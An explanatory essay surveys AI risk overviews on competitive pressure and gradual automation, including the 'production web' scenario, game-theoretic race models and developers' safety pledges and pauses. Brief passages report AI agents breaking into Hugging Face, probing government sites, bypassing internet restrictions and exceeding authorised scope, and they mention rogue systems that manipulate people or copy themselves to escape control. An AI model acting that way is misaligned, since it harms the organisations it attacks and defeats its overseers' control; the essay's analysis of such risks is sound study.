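# Remedies for competitive pressure and gradual automation in the AI risk overviews of 2023 and 2024

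## What the overviews warn of and what they propose

Competitive pressure and gradual automation could each lead people to lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) without a sudden attack or accident. Competitive pressure is the incentive to take a risk or adopt a technology because rivals who do so would otherwise win. Gradual automation is the step-by-step transfer of work and decisions from people to AI systems, in which each step makes sense on its own. The feared result of the two together is a slow failure, in which people lose control gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happened.

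Several overviews of AI risk discussed this possibility alongside the better-known dangers of terrorism, war and machines with hostile aims. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for general readers, sorted the dangers into malicious use, an "AI race", accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that escape control. It drew part of its case from Hendrycks's earlier paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argued that competition between firms and between armies acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classified harms to society by who is accountable for them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, set out a plan for governments and companies.

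Agreement among these four works is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be, because Hendrycks contributed to two of them and Russell to two. The works warn about a mechanism and support their warnings with reasoning, industrial history and invented stories, so readers have to judge them by how coherent that mechanism is.

### From competition to dependence

The race that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is dangerous because of the situation the competitors are in, even if none of them bears any ill will. It has a military and a corporate half. The corporate half begins with developers, the organisations that build and train AI models. A developer that follows rigorous safety procedures takes longer to bring a product to market. If customers reward whoever arrives first, careful developers lose ground to careless ones, and even those who would like to slow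 down must hurry.

The evidence for this comes mostly from older industries. Ford, facing a rising share of imported cars in the 1960s, planned to design and manufacture a new model in only 25 months. The resulting Pinto had a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus, with too little pilot training and too little testing of a new stabilising system. Two crashes killed 346 people. At a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, managers cut spending on maintenance and staff training as profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak killed thousands. In mid-2023 there was less evidence from AI itself. The main case was Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine that February, when its chief executive announced the start of a race. Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened to harm users.

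These cases make it plausible that competition wears down safety margins. Each also involved an identifiable company, a dangerous product or plant, and victims with someone to sue, all of which a slow failure would lack. A jury found Ford liable for the Pinto deaths, for example.

The second part of the corporate argument concerns deployers, the firms and public bodies that use AI systems in their own work, and applies even if those systems have no defects. Once AI systems perform a task faster and more cheaply than employees, a company that keeps its employees will lose to one that replaces them, as a clothing maker with hand looms would lose to one with industrial looms. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI may differ from earlier machines, which made human labour more productive. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal on its own. At human level, it could do whatever a person can,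 at all hours and in as many copies as its owner wants. Mass unemployment would then leave people dependent on the owners of these systems. Automation could also reach AI research. A developer with a system capable of world-class research could run 10,000 copies at a hundred times human speed and perhaps make decades of progress in a few months, faster than anyone could learn to manage or regulate the results.

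Another risk besides unemployment is enfeeblement, in which people who rely on AI lose skills and know-how until they can no longer manage without it. The process reinforces itself. Society's problems become faster and more complicated, people hand over more functions to AI systems out of convenience, and the only workable way to handle the resulting complexity may be to rely on AI even more. AI takes over nearly all intellectual work first and physical work later. People then have little use for skills and little reason to acquire them, and humanity eventually loses effective control, even if society provides for everyone who has lost a job.

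Hendrycks, writing alone, adds time pressure as a cause, because when events move at machine speed, staying competitive may require letting machines decide. He observes that many people barely know their way around their own neighbourhood without a map application, and that two-thirds of respondents in a 2021 survey could not spell "separate". These everyday examples suggest that a skill fades once people rely on a tool for it, but they do little to support the much larger claim that a whole society could lose the ability to run itself and fail to relearn it in time.

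Human checks may not catch the process early. In the scenario that Hendrycks sketches, overseers at first examine the output of AI systems with care, but after they find nothing to correct for months or years, firms drop the checks in the name of efficiency. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back expensive human verification of AI decisions or lose to rivals that do. AI systems would then have no need to plot for influence that people had "freely handed over". The paper gives this point one paragraph and spends much longer on autonomous systems with undesirable goals, which might hack, manipulate people or copy themselves across the world's servers to escape control. Most of its remedies address that second danger.

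### The production web

The fullest account of a slow failure is a fictional story by Critch and Russell, in which competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. One vendor produces a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots together can do almost any job. At first, productivity soars, the average quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies keep human workers on principle and can't match their competitors' prices.

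Then automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing begin trading in a pattern that lets them supply one another with everything they need. This closed loop of production and consumption is the "production web". Each company in it pursues a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors find no human-readable paper trail, and board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time the public agrees that something is wrong, the web's facilities are secure and everywhere, and people depend on them for basic needs, while arable land, drinking water and even atmospheric oxygen dwindle. At best, people manage to shut the web down and endure decades of deprivation. At worst, they fight the automated companies or die before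 they can organise a defence.

The story goes beyond the argument from hand looms because its firms, which automate to work faster internally, also prefer to trade with firms that work as fast as they do. A company with human negotiators would therefore lose partners as well as customers. If that is right, the pressure to automate grows as more firms automate, and late adopters have less choice than early ones.

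The story depends on strong assumptions, including that robots can build almost anything and that governments fail to act while life is still improving. Critch and Russell consider the objection that an industry that people create will go on serving people. They reply that colonies began by depending on a home nation and some later revolted, and that the fossil fuel industry, which people also built, is now very hard to shut down or regulate. Both comparisons involve organisations whose human members had their own interests to defend. It is disputed whether a network of automated firms would resist control in a similar way, so the comparisons show only that people can remain dependent on an industry after they want to be rid of it. That is enough reason to take the story seriously as a description of how people might get stuck.

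### Harm without a culprit

It would be hard to blame any one group for the production web, since the software vendors sold a useful tool, the managers made their firms more profitable, and the customers bought cheaper goods. Critch and Russell built their classification around cases like this. It is a decision tree modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The first question is whether some unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, further questions distinguish between impacts that were bigger than its makers expected, impacts that were worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal use, and use by states as a weapon. If not, the harm belongs to "Type 1", diffusion of responsibility.

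Their real example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can jointly do what none of their owners wanted, but weaker evidence for a slow failure, because everyone could see it immediately and nobody depended on it continuing.

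This kind of pressure may be called diffuse because many parties' ordinary choices produce it, and no one party causes the result or could stop it alone. Hendrycks explains most generally why diffuse pressure is hard to remedy. Much AI safety research tries to give an AI system the right objective, but he argues for two reasons that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system".

Parts of the same organisation can have conflicting goals. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign for Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same government, ran one for them to eat less saturated fat. A similar conflict could arise when an AI system delegates parts of a task to other systems, because each protects its own part. Even when parties share a goal and each acts reasonably, the combined result can be one that nobody wanted. No fisher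 wants the fish to disappear, but each gains by catching as many as possible, since one boat's restraint makes no difference. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all. Hendrycks also cites the economist Thomas Schelling, whose model of housing showed that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity.

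His conclusion is about AI agents, but nearly all his examples are about people and institutions, and the conclusion applies readily to firms. A rule that makes each AI product safe for its buyer would leave the buyer's incentive to replace staff unchanged. It might even strengthen that incentive, because a safer product is a better substitute for an employee.

He argues on evolutionary grounds that restraint by some developers would not be enough. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Systems under fewer constraints have more options, so they tend to spread whatever the more scrupulous developers do. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with the history of two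 companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital against better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which meant to concentrate on safety research and later accepted that it had to sell products too. This history shows that the need for money can change an organisation's plans, but it is not by itself evidence that either company's products became less safe.

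### Six suggestions for the race

Against the whole of the AI race, military and corporate, Hendrycks and colleagues list six measures:

1. Safety regulation would hold all developers to a common standard, so that none gains by cutting corners. They want independent regulators who write rules before a catastrophe, and rules that favour firms with higher safety standards over firms with better lawyers.
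2. Data documentation would oblige companies to report and justify the sources of the data they use.
3. Human oversight, a requirement that a person can review, change or stop a decision made by an AI system, would apply to important decisions and above all to the launch of nuclear weapons.
4. AI for cyberdefence would make attacks on computer systems less likely to succeed.
5. International coordination, from informal agreements to treaties with verification, would let countries keep high standards with less fear that others will undercut them.
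6. Public control would put general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, directly in the hands of governments. Nations might develop it in a joint project on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

The chapter warns of mass unemployment and a gradual slide into dependence, but none of the six measures it proposes mentions jobs, human skills or the pace at which firms automate. The measures deal almost entirely with how developers build AI and how states use it. The chapter discusses the pace of AI development in its case for data documentation and in a closing sketch of an ideal future, where careful analysis sets the speed of research and each generation of systems goes through years of testing and "societal integration" before work on the next begins. Even then, a company could still quickly automate its accounts department with a model that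 had passed every test.

Human oversight is the proposed remedy closest to the deployer, but the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for it fits poorly with their warning. They say people should stay involved because the inner workings of AI systems are inscrutable and their results, though often reasonable, are not highly reliable. By that reasoning, the case for oversight weakens as the systems improve, and improvement is what drives the slide into dependence. They see part of the difficulty, adding that the parties will have to coordinate to maintain such standards under future competitive pressures. Oversight therefore cannot counter competitive pressure by itself.

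Of the proposed remedies, public control is the closest logical fit for the economic side of the warning. The argument is that private firms may never take full account of AI's externalities, the costs that their decisions impose on others. Lost skills and a dependent population would be such costs. But the example that follows is about states, and the claimed benefit of a joint project is a lower risk of an arms race.

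The list omits legal liability, which Hendrycks and colleagues put in their chapter on malicious use, alongside biosecurity and restricted access to dangerous models. They argue that developers and providers of general-purpose AI should pay for the harm their systems do because they have the most control over those systems. Strict liability, which makes firms pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, would push them to insure themselves and charge prices that reflect externalities. They add that any regime should at least cover harms that companies could have averted by more careful development or testing. This is closer to negligence, under which firms pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The choice between the two standards matters a good deal for slow failure, where every party may have been careful. Their argument about externalities would have applied equally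 well in the chapter on the race.

### Inspecting products and watching the whole

The overviews draw their models for AI regulation from industries in which regulators examine a product before the public uses it. Hendrycks points to the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves the design and airworthiness of new aircraft and keeps revising its rules as lessons accumulate. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years. He adds that aviation rules are "written in blood" and that rules for AI must come before the disaster. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because part of the safety record he admires came from regulators who studied crashes, and a slow failure produces no crash to study.

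Critch and Russell model their proposal on food and drug regulation, which fits gradual harm better. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health across a population, even if nobody could notice the lead in any one meal. Regulators solved the problem by classifying and testing products and by making shops and pharmacies keep legible records. Critch and Russell propose that algorithms should eventually be treated the same way, and that companies might have to report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money or controlled substances. But an inspector can measure the lead in a meal, whereas no single piece of software in the production web contains the fault.

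Critch and Russell appear to recognise this, because they ask for more than audits of individual companies. When many agents together produce a harm, they say, the agents need new norms of behaviour, and regulators need foresight and coordination. One or more institutions would have to monitor the "algorithmic economy", their term for the worldwide interaction of computing and communications systems, and judge, among other things, whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. Of all the proposals in the four works, this one addresses diffuse pressure most directly, but it is also among the least finished. They leave open whether the monitoring should fall to a government agency, an international body, a professional organisation or the public at large, and they say it would require a new discipline drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.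 An institution that detected a closed loop would also need the power to break it. They say little about that power, though they warn that rules in a few jurisdictions may only determine where harmful algorithms run.

The plan in *Science* is more practical and has a different aim. Bengio and colleagues want developers of frontier AI, the few most powerful systems, to bear the burden of proof. A developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep risk within the government's limits. External auditors would have deep access to models from the start of development. The law would hold developers and owners accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. Companies and public funders would devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would prepare to license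 development, halt it, and "restrict their autonomy in key societal roles".

That last phrase is the plan's only direct answer to influence that people hand over freely, and the plan doesn't elaborate on it. The rest of the design may miss gradual automation because requirements tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and because Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare small, predictable models from undue burdens. Both choices are sensible if the danger is a powerful system that escapes. But dependence could grow through thousands of ordinary systems, each well below any milestone, in offices that regulators of frontier AI would not inspect.

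### A Leviathan of AIs, and an end to competition

Hendrycks's more unusual answer to the problem of many agents is for AI systems with differing goals to band together, with human help, and restrain any one system that behaves selfishly or seeks power. Human groups, unlike those of many other social animals, often do the same to stop their strongest member from dominating them. He calls this arrangement an AI "Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective power strong enough to keep the peace.

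He acknowledges that the arrangement fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and that power often does concentrate in that way. The members might also collude against people, a result he calls catastrophic, so humans would have to remain part of the arrangement. Yet people would have little to offer advanced AI systems in return. Engineers could make the systems depend on human wellbeing in order to function, but evolutionary pressure might eventually produce systems that get around this. In his summary, a Leviathan exchanges the risk from a single agent for risks to the whole system. Even if it worked, it would do little against gradual automation, because it polices AI systems that misbehave, and a firm that automates its work breaks no rule. It would also add to that automation by handing the policing of AI largely to AI systems.

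Only Hendrycks offers a remedy for enfeeblement itself. He treats it as a consequence of badly chosen objectives, because a system that aims to be as helpful as possible may leave its users helpless. To protect neglected values, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI system simulates delegates for several moral theories, gives each theory a share of seats according to how likely people think it is to be true, and acts on the outcome of the delegates' bargaining. This could stop a system from pursuing only one value, but it does not address users' reliance on the system, which may even grow if the system weighs their interests well. Hendrycks concedes that making AI useful without eroding human abilities remains a challenge.

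His closing appeal is for corporations and nations to recognise a common threat and cooperate, on an unprecedented scale, to eliminate competitive pressure, the root of the problem. If they succeeded, the argument from selection would lose its force, and so would much of the argument from hand looms. But getting them to cooperate is itself a collective action problem, and the earlier paper says little about what would keep a firm to the agreement when a rival defects, apart from the hope that an external danger can lead competitors to set aside their differences.

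The table lists each remedy beside the hazard under which it appears in the overview. Where the overview doesn't specify who should act, the last column gives the party that would have to.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Hazard under which they listed it | Party it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, military and corporate | Developers |
| Data documentation | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Companies that train and deploy models |
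| Human oversight of important decisions | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, with nuclear command as the main example | Users of AI in important decisions, especially nuclear-armed states |
| AI for cyberdefence | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, cyberwarfare | Defenders of computer systems |
| International coordination | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | States |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | States, in place of private developers |
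| Legal liability, possibly strict | Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Developers and providers of general-purpose AI |
| Moral parliament | Hendrycks | Erosion of human values, including enfeeblement | Developers |
| Approval on the aviation model | Hendrycks | Conflict and collective problems among many AI agents | Developers |
| AI Leviathan | Hendrycks | Selfish AI agents and conflict among them | Designers of AI agents, and the agents |
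| Cooperation to end competitive pressure | Hendrycks | Natural selection among AI systems | Corporations and nations that develop AI |
| New norms, and regulation on the food and drug model | Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | Companies that make or run algorithms |
| Oversight of the "algorithmic economy" | Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | New or existing public institutions |
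| Safety cases and external audits | Bengio and colleagues | Extreme risks from frontier AI | Frontier developers |
| Liability for foreseeable and preventable harm | Bengio and colleagues | Extreme risks from frontier AI | Frontier developers and owners |
| Licensing, and power to halt development | Bengio and colleagues | Systems that could circumvent human control | Frontier developers |
| Limits on AI autonomy in key societal roles | Bengio and colleagues | Systems that could circumvent human control | Governments, and deployers by implication |

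## Why competitors cut safety and replace people

The pressure to rush AI development and the pressure to replace staff work differently and may call for different remedies, though the overviews treat both as parts of one race.

### Two developers in a race

Suppose two developers are building similar systems, and each can work carefully or fast. The numbers below are illustrative profits.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
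|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 10 each | 2 for the firm, 14 for the rival |
| Firm is fast | 14 for the firm, 2 for the rival | 5 each |

A firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 14 instead of 10 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 2 against a fast one. Both firms therefore go fast and get 5 each, although each would get 10 if both were careful.

A penalty for going fast makes both firms careful if it is above 4 and applies to both. A firm that goes fast then keeps less than 10 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a fast one, so it does better by being careful in either case. A penalty of 3.5 would be too small, because going fast against a careful rival would still bring 10.5. Each firm would hope to go fast while the other was careful. If a penalty above 4 applies to only one firm, that firm becomes careful and earns 2, while its rival goes fast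 and earns 14. A company that binds itself by a promise or a country that regulates on its own is in the same position as the penalized firm.

### What makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how the danger depends on the number of competitors and on what they know about one another. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", *e*, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success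 is as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Lowering safety, *s*, by a tiny amount raises the chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* times *e*. The added risk of disaster lowers the expected payoff by the same tiny amount times the chance of winning anyway, which is 1/*n* for *n* equal teams. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if μ/(*en*) is at least 1. More teams and more enmity both lower this value.

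Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that differences in skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, take full precautions, and the risk is zero. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the corresponding risks are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that learns of a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a large lead allows caution.

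However, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters greatly, because only weak teams then take safety risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Lower enmity always helps, so Armstrong and colleagues favour trust-building, shared discoveries and mergers between teams.

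Their teams choose once, in a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release one model after another and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, accounts for this by letting two profit-seeking firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

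If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses some distance above the threshold until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race is still possible even when that research nearly keeps up with the firms.

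This shows that restraint can arise without a government, but the risk needed to produce it may be higher than the public would accept. Firms do better by pacing together than by racing together only when the risk of disaster outweighs the profit growth they give up. For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advanced at half the speed of a race, pacing would give up 5 percentage points of growth. The two firms would then be better off racing at any effective risk below 5 per cent a year. They also hold back only because the disaster would ruin them, so a slow failure during which they went on making money would give them no such reason.

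Fudenberg and Koh find instead that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two models conflict less than they seem to. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms that can react can use it to deter cheating. Competing developers do react to one another, so openness about internal models is more likely to help than the 2013 result suggests.

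Evidence on how people behave in such a race is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

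The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was higher, but found no difference between the groups at 60 and 90 per cent. A separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. These patterns need confirmation, because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. Every player also had a rival, so there is no comparison with people who had none. Still, raising an already high private risk did little to slow these players, so a penalty might also do less in practice than the payoff table suggests.

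### When rivals can hold back together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when AI companies would keep up their spending on safety in the expectation that others would do the same. All three worked at OpenAI. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else. The paper gives five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to entries in the payoff table:

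- Each firm is more confident that its rival will be careful.
- Mutual care brings more than the 10 in the table.
- A careful firm with a fast rival loses less, so that it earns more than 2.
- A fast firm gains less from a careful rival, so that it earns less than 14.
- Mutual haste is worse for both than 5.

With these payoffs, trust does not help, because even a firm certain that its rival would be careful would choose the 14 from exploiting it over the 10 from being careful too. If the reward for exploiting a careful rival fell from 14 to 8, being careful would be the better choice for any firm that thought its rival was more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Promises and inspections would then be useful. Outside pressure and voluntary cooperation can therefore support each other, because a law can reduce the gain from cheating while openness builds trust.

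Repetition helps too. A firm that cheats gains 4 in that round, but if its rival then goes fast permanently, it loses 5 in every later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the firm values the next round less than four-ninths as much as the present one. Repetition deters cheating only if the rival notices it and neither firm knows that a given round is the last. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make development more like a single round, because one advance could put a company too far ahead for others to catch up.

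They also ask why pharmaceutical companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard of safety to a level that most people accept. Industries have a mixed record of policing themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the Institute and can impose sanctions.

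Two of their assumptions may make the outlook seem worse than it is. They treat companies as caring only about profit, a worst case that they don't believe is true, and assume that the first to market gains at least a moderate advantage. But in many industries, latecomers have done better by learning from the pioneer's mistakes. If AI turns out to be like those industries, developers have less reason to hurry.

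### What developers have done

Some developers that promised restraint now face competition. In 2018 OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Askell and colleagues cite this commitment as a way to avoid a close and harmful finish to the race. It leaves much to judgement, including which rivals count as safety-conscious.

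Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before it reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. It now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to delay development only under certain conditions, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a *Time* report. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to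 competitors, and *Version 3.4*, in force since July, retains it.

Anthropic's explanation closely matches the payoff table. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new condition also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a front-runner can be more cautious as its lead grows.

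This is good evidence that competition can undo a promise, since the company gave competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that a pause would have been futile, because a company that wants to keep selling has an interest in believing that. The old promise may also have been less absolute than it looked, since LessWrong commenters discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether such policies had ever implied that a company would stop even if others did not.

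Events later in 2026 suggest the opposite. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier forms of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1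 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Competition therefore does not always override caution. Both companies accepted delays in a close race, and OpenAI also shelved a model, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that outsiders could see and trace to the company. A developer whose agents break into other organisations can expect lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation, so a pause may have served its commercial interest as well as the public's. The shelved model had a defect that would have troubled its buyers. None of these decisions concerned a system that behaved well and put people out of work. The record fits a narrower claim, that companies hold back when a danger is visible and likely to harm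 them, and find it much harder when the harm would fall on everyone or come later.

### How experts rate the race

A large survey suggests that many specialists take the race seriously and think its risks can be reduced. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey defined "competitive dynamics" as developers or states rushing AI into use to gain an advantage, and so releasing unsafe or error-prone systems. The experts rated its expected severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if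 organisations and governments took no further measures, and at 7 per cent with pragmatic, cost-effective measures, one of the largest falls for any risk. For inequality and unemployment, the figure was still 11 per cent with such measures.

The gap between those last two figures is consistent with the idea that a race among developers is easier to remedy than the effects of automation, but doesn't prove it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert may have imagined a different package. A risk with a high starting figure also has more room to fall. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars could count as "catastrophic". People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists often assign higher odds to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. For these reasons,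 the percentages are best read as a ranking of concerns.

### A hundred firms that replace their staff

Another example with illustrative numbers shows the second pressure. Each of 100 deployers is deciding whether to replace its staff with an AI system. Replacement saves a firm 3 but causes a loss of 5 spread evenly over all 100 firms, perhaps because dismissed workers buy less or because fewer people know the trade. A firm that replaces its staff bears only 0.05 of the loss it causes, so it gains 2.95 whatever the other firms do. All 100 therefore replace their staff, and each saves 3, loses 5 and ends up 2 worse off than if none had. As in the production web, this happens without any firm's system malfunctioning.

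A charge of 4.95 on each replacement, equal to the loss that falls on the other 99 firms, would stop the process, because a firm that paid it would end at minus 2 even if it acted alone. Any charge above 2.95 would also work here, but one that matches the harm still allows automation that is worth having. If each replacement caused a loss of only 1, the matching charge would be 0.99, and a firm would still gain 2 by going ahead. Firms should go ahead in that case, because all 100 would end up 2 better off, and a ban would prevent that gain. But to match the charge to the harm, whoever sets it has to know whether the loss is 5 or 1.

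*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this problem, in which firms lose customers' spending. When a firm automates a job, the industry as a whole loses ℓ, which is the worker's wage, times the share of it that the worker does not recover from a new job or benefits, times the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. With *N* identical firms, the firm that automates the job bears only ℓ/*N*. Firms therefore automate more jobs than would maximise their joint profits. The excess, as a share of all jobs, is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where *k* measures how quickly jobs get harder to automate as more are automated.

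A monopolist bears the whole loss of demand caused by its automation, so it automates no more than is good for it. Excess automation grows with the number of competitors. In one example, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers recover 30 per cent of lost income, and they spend half their income in the industry. Firms in a highly competitive market then automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly, and both workers and owners lose. This happens even though every firm in the model can foresee how automation affects demand.

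The model does not show that automation is actually excessive. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would turn negative, firms would automate too little, and the right correction would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to higher wages eventually, but note that displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The model also assumes that firms choose only once and all belong to one industry. Above all, it includes only financial effects. Enfeeblement could be added to the same equation as a further loss, but nobody knows how to quantify it, and much of it would fall on people who own no firm.

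Voluntary restraint is harder to sustain among deployers than among developers. Two rival developers can watch each other and retaliate, but when one deployer replaces its staff, each of the other 99 loses only 0.05, which is too little to notice and hardly worth punishing.

### Four questions to ask of any remedy

The two examples and the developers' record suggest four tests for the remedies that the overviews propose.

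1. Whom does it bind? A rule for developers leaves the sums of the hundred deployers as they were.
2. What event triggers it? OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins and other incidents, but firms that replace their staff with reliable systems produce nothing comparable.
3. Does it change what pays for all rivals at once? A penalty above 4 works if both developers face it, and a penalty on one of them hands the market to the other.
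4. Does it survive when its enforcer is under the same pressure? A regulator whose government wants its own companies to win may relax the rule as soon as it begins to hurt.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave the main responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Competition can tempt developers to lobby for looser rules, so the two groups risk "weakening together" when each should make up for the other's failings. States also compete with each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a state that slows down alone to improve safety becomes less secure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the harm from an uncontrolled system to the calculation and argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead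 states to a moratorium.

Anthropic's original pledge did well on the second question because its trigger was a level of capability, so the company could have paused before anyone was hurt. But the pledge bound only Anthropic and did not change its rivals' incentives. Anthropic also had to enforce the pledge on itself, and when the pressure grew, its chief executive and board approved a replacement.

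## Safety regulation of AI developers

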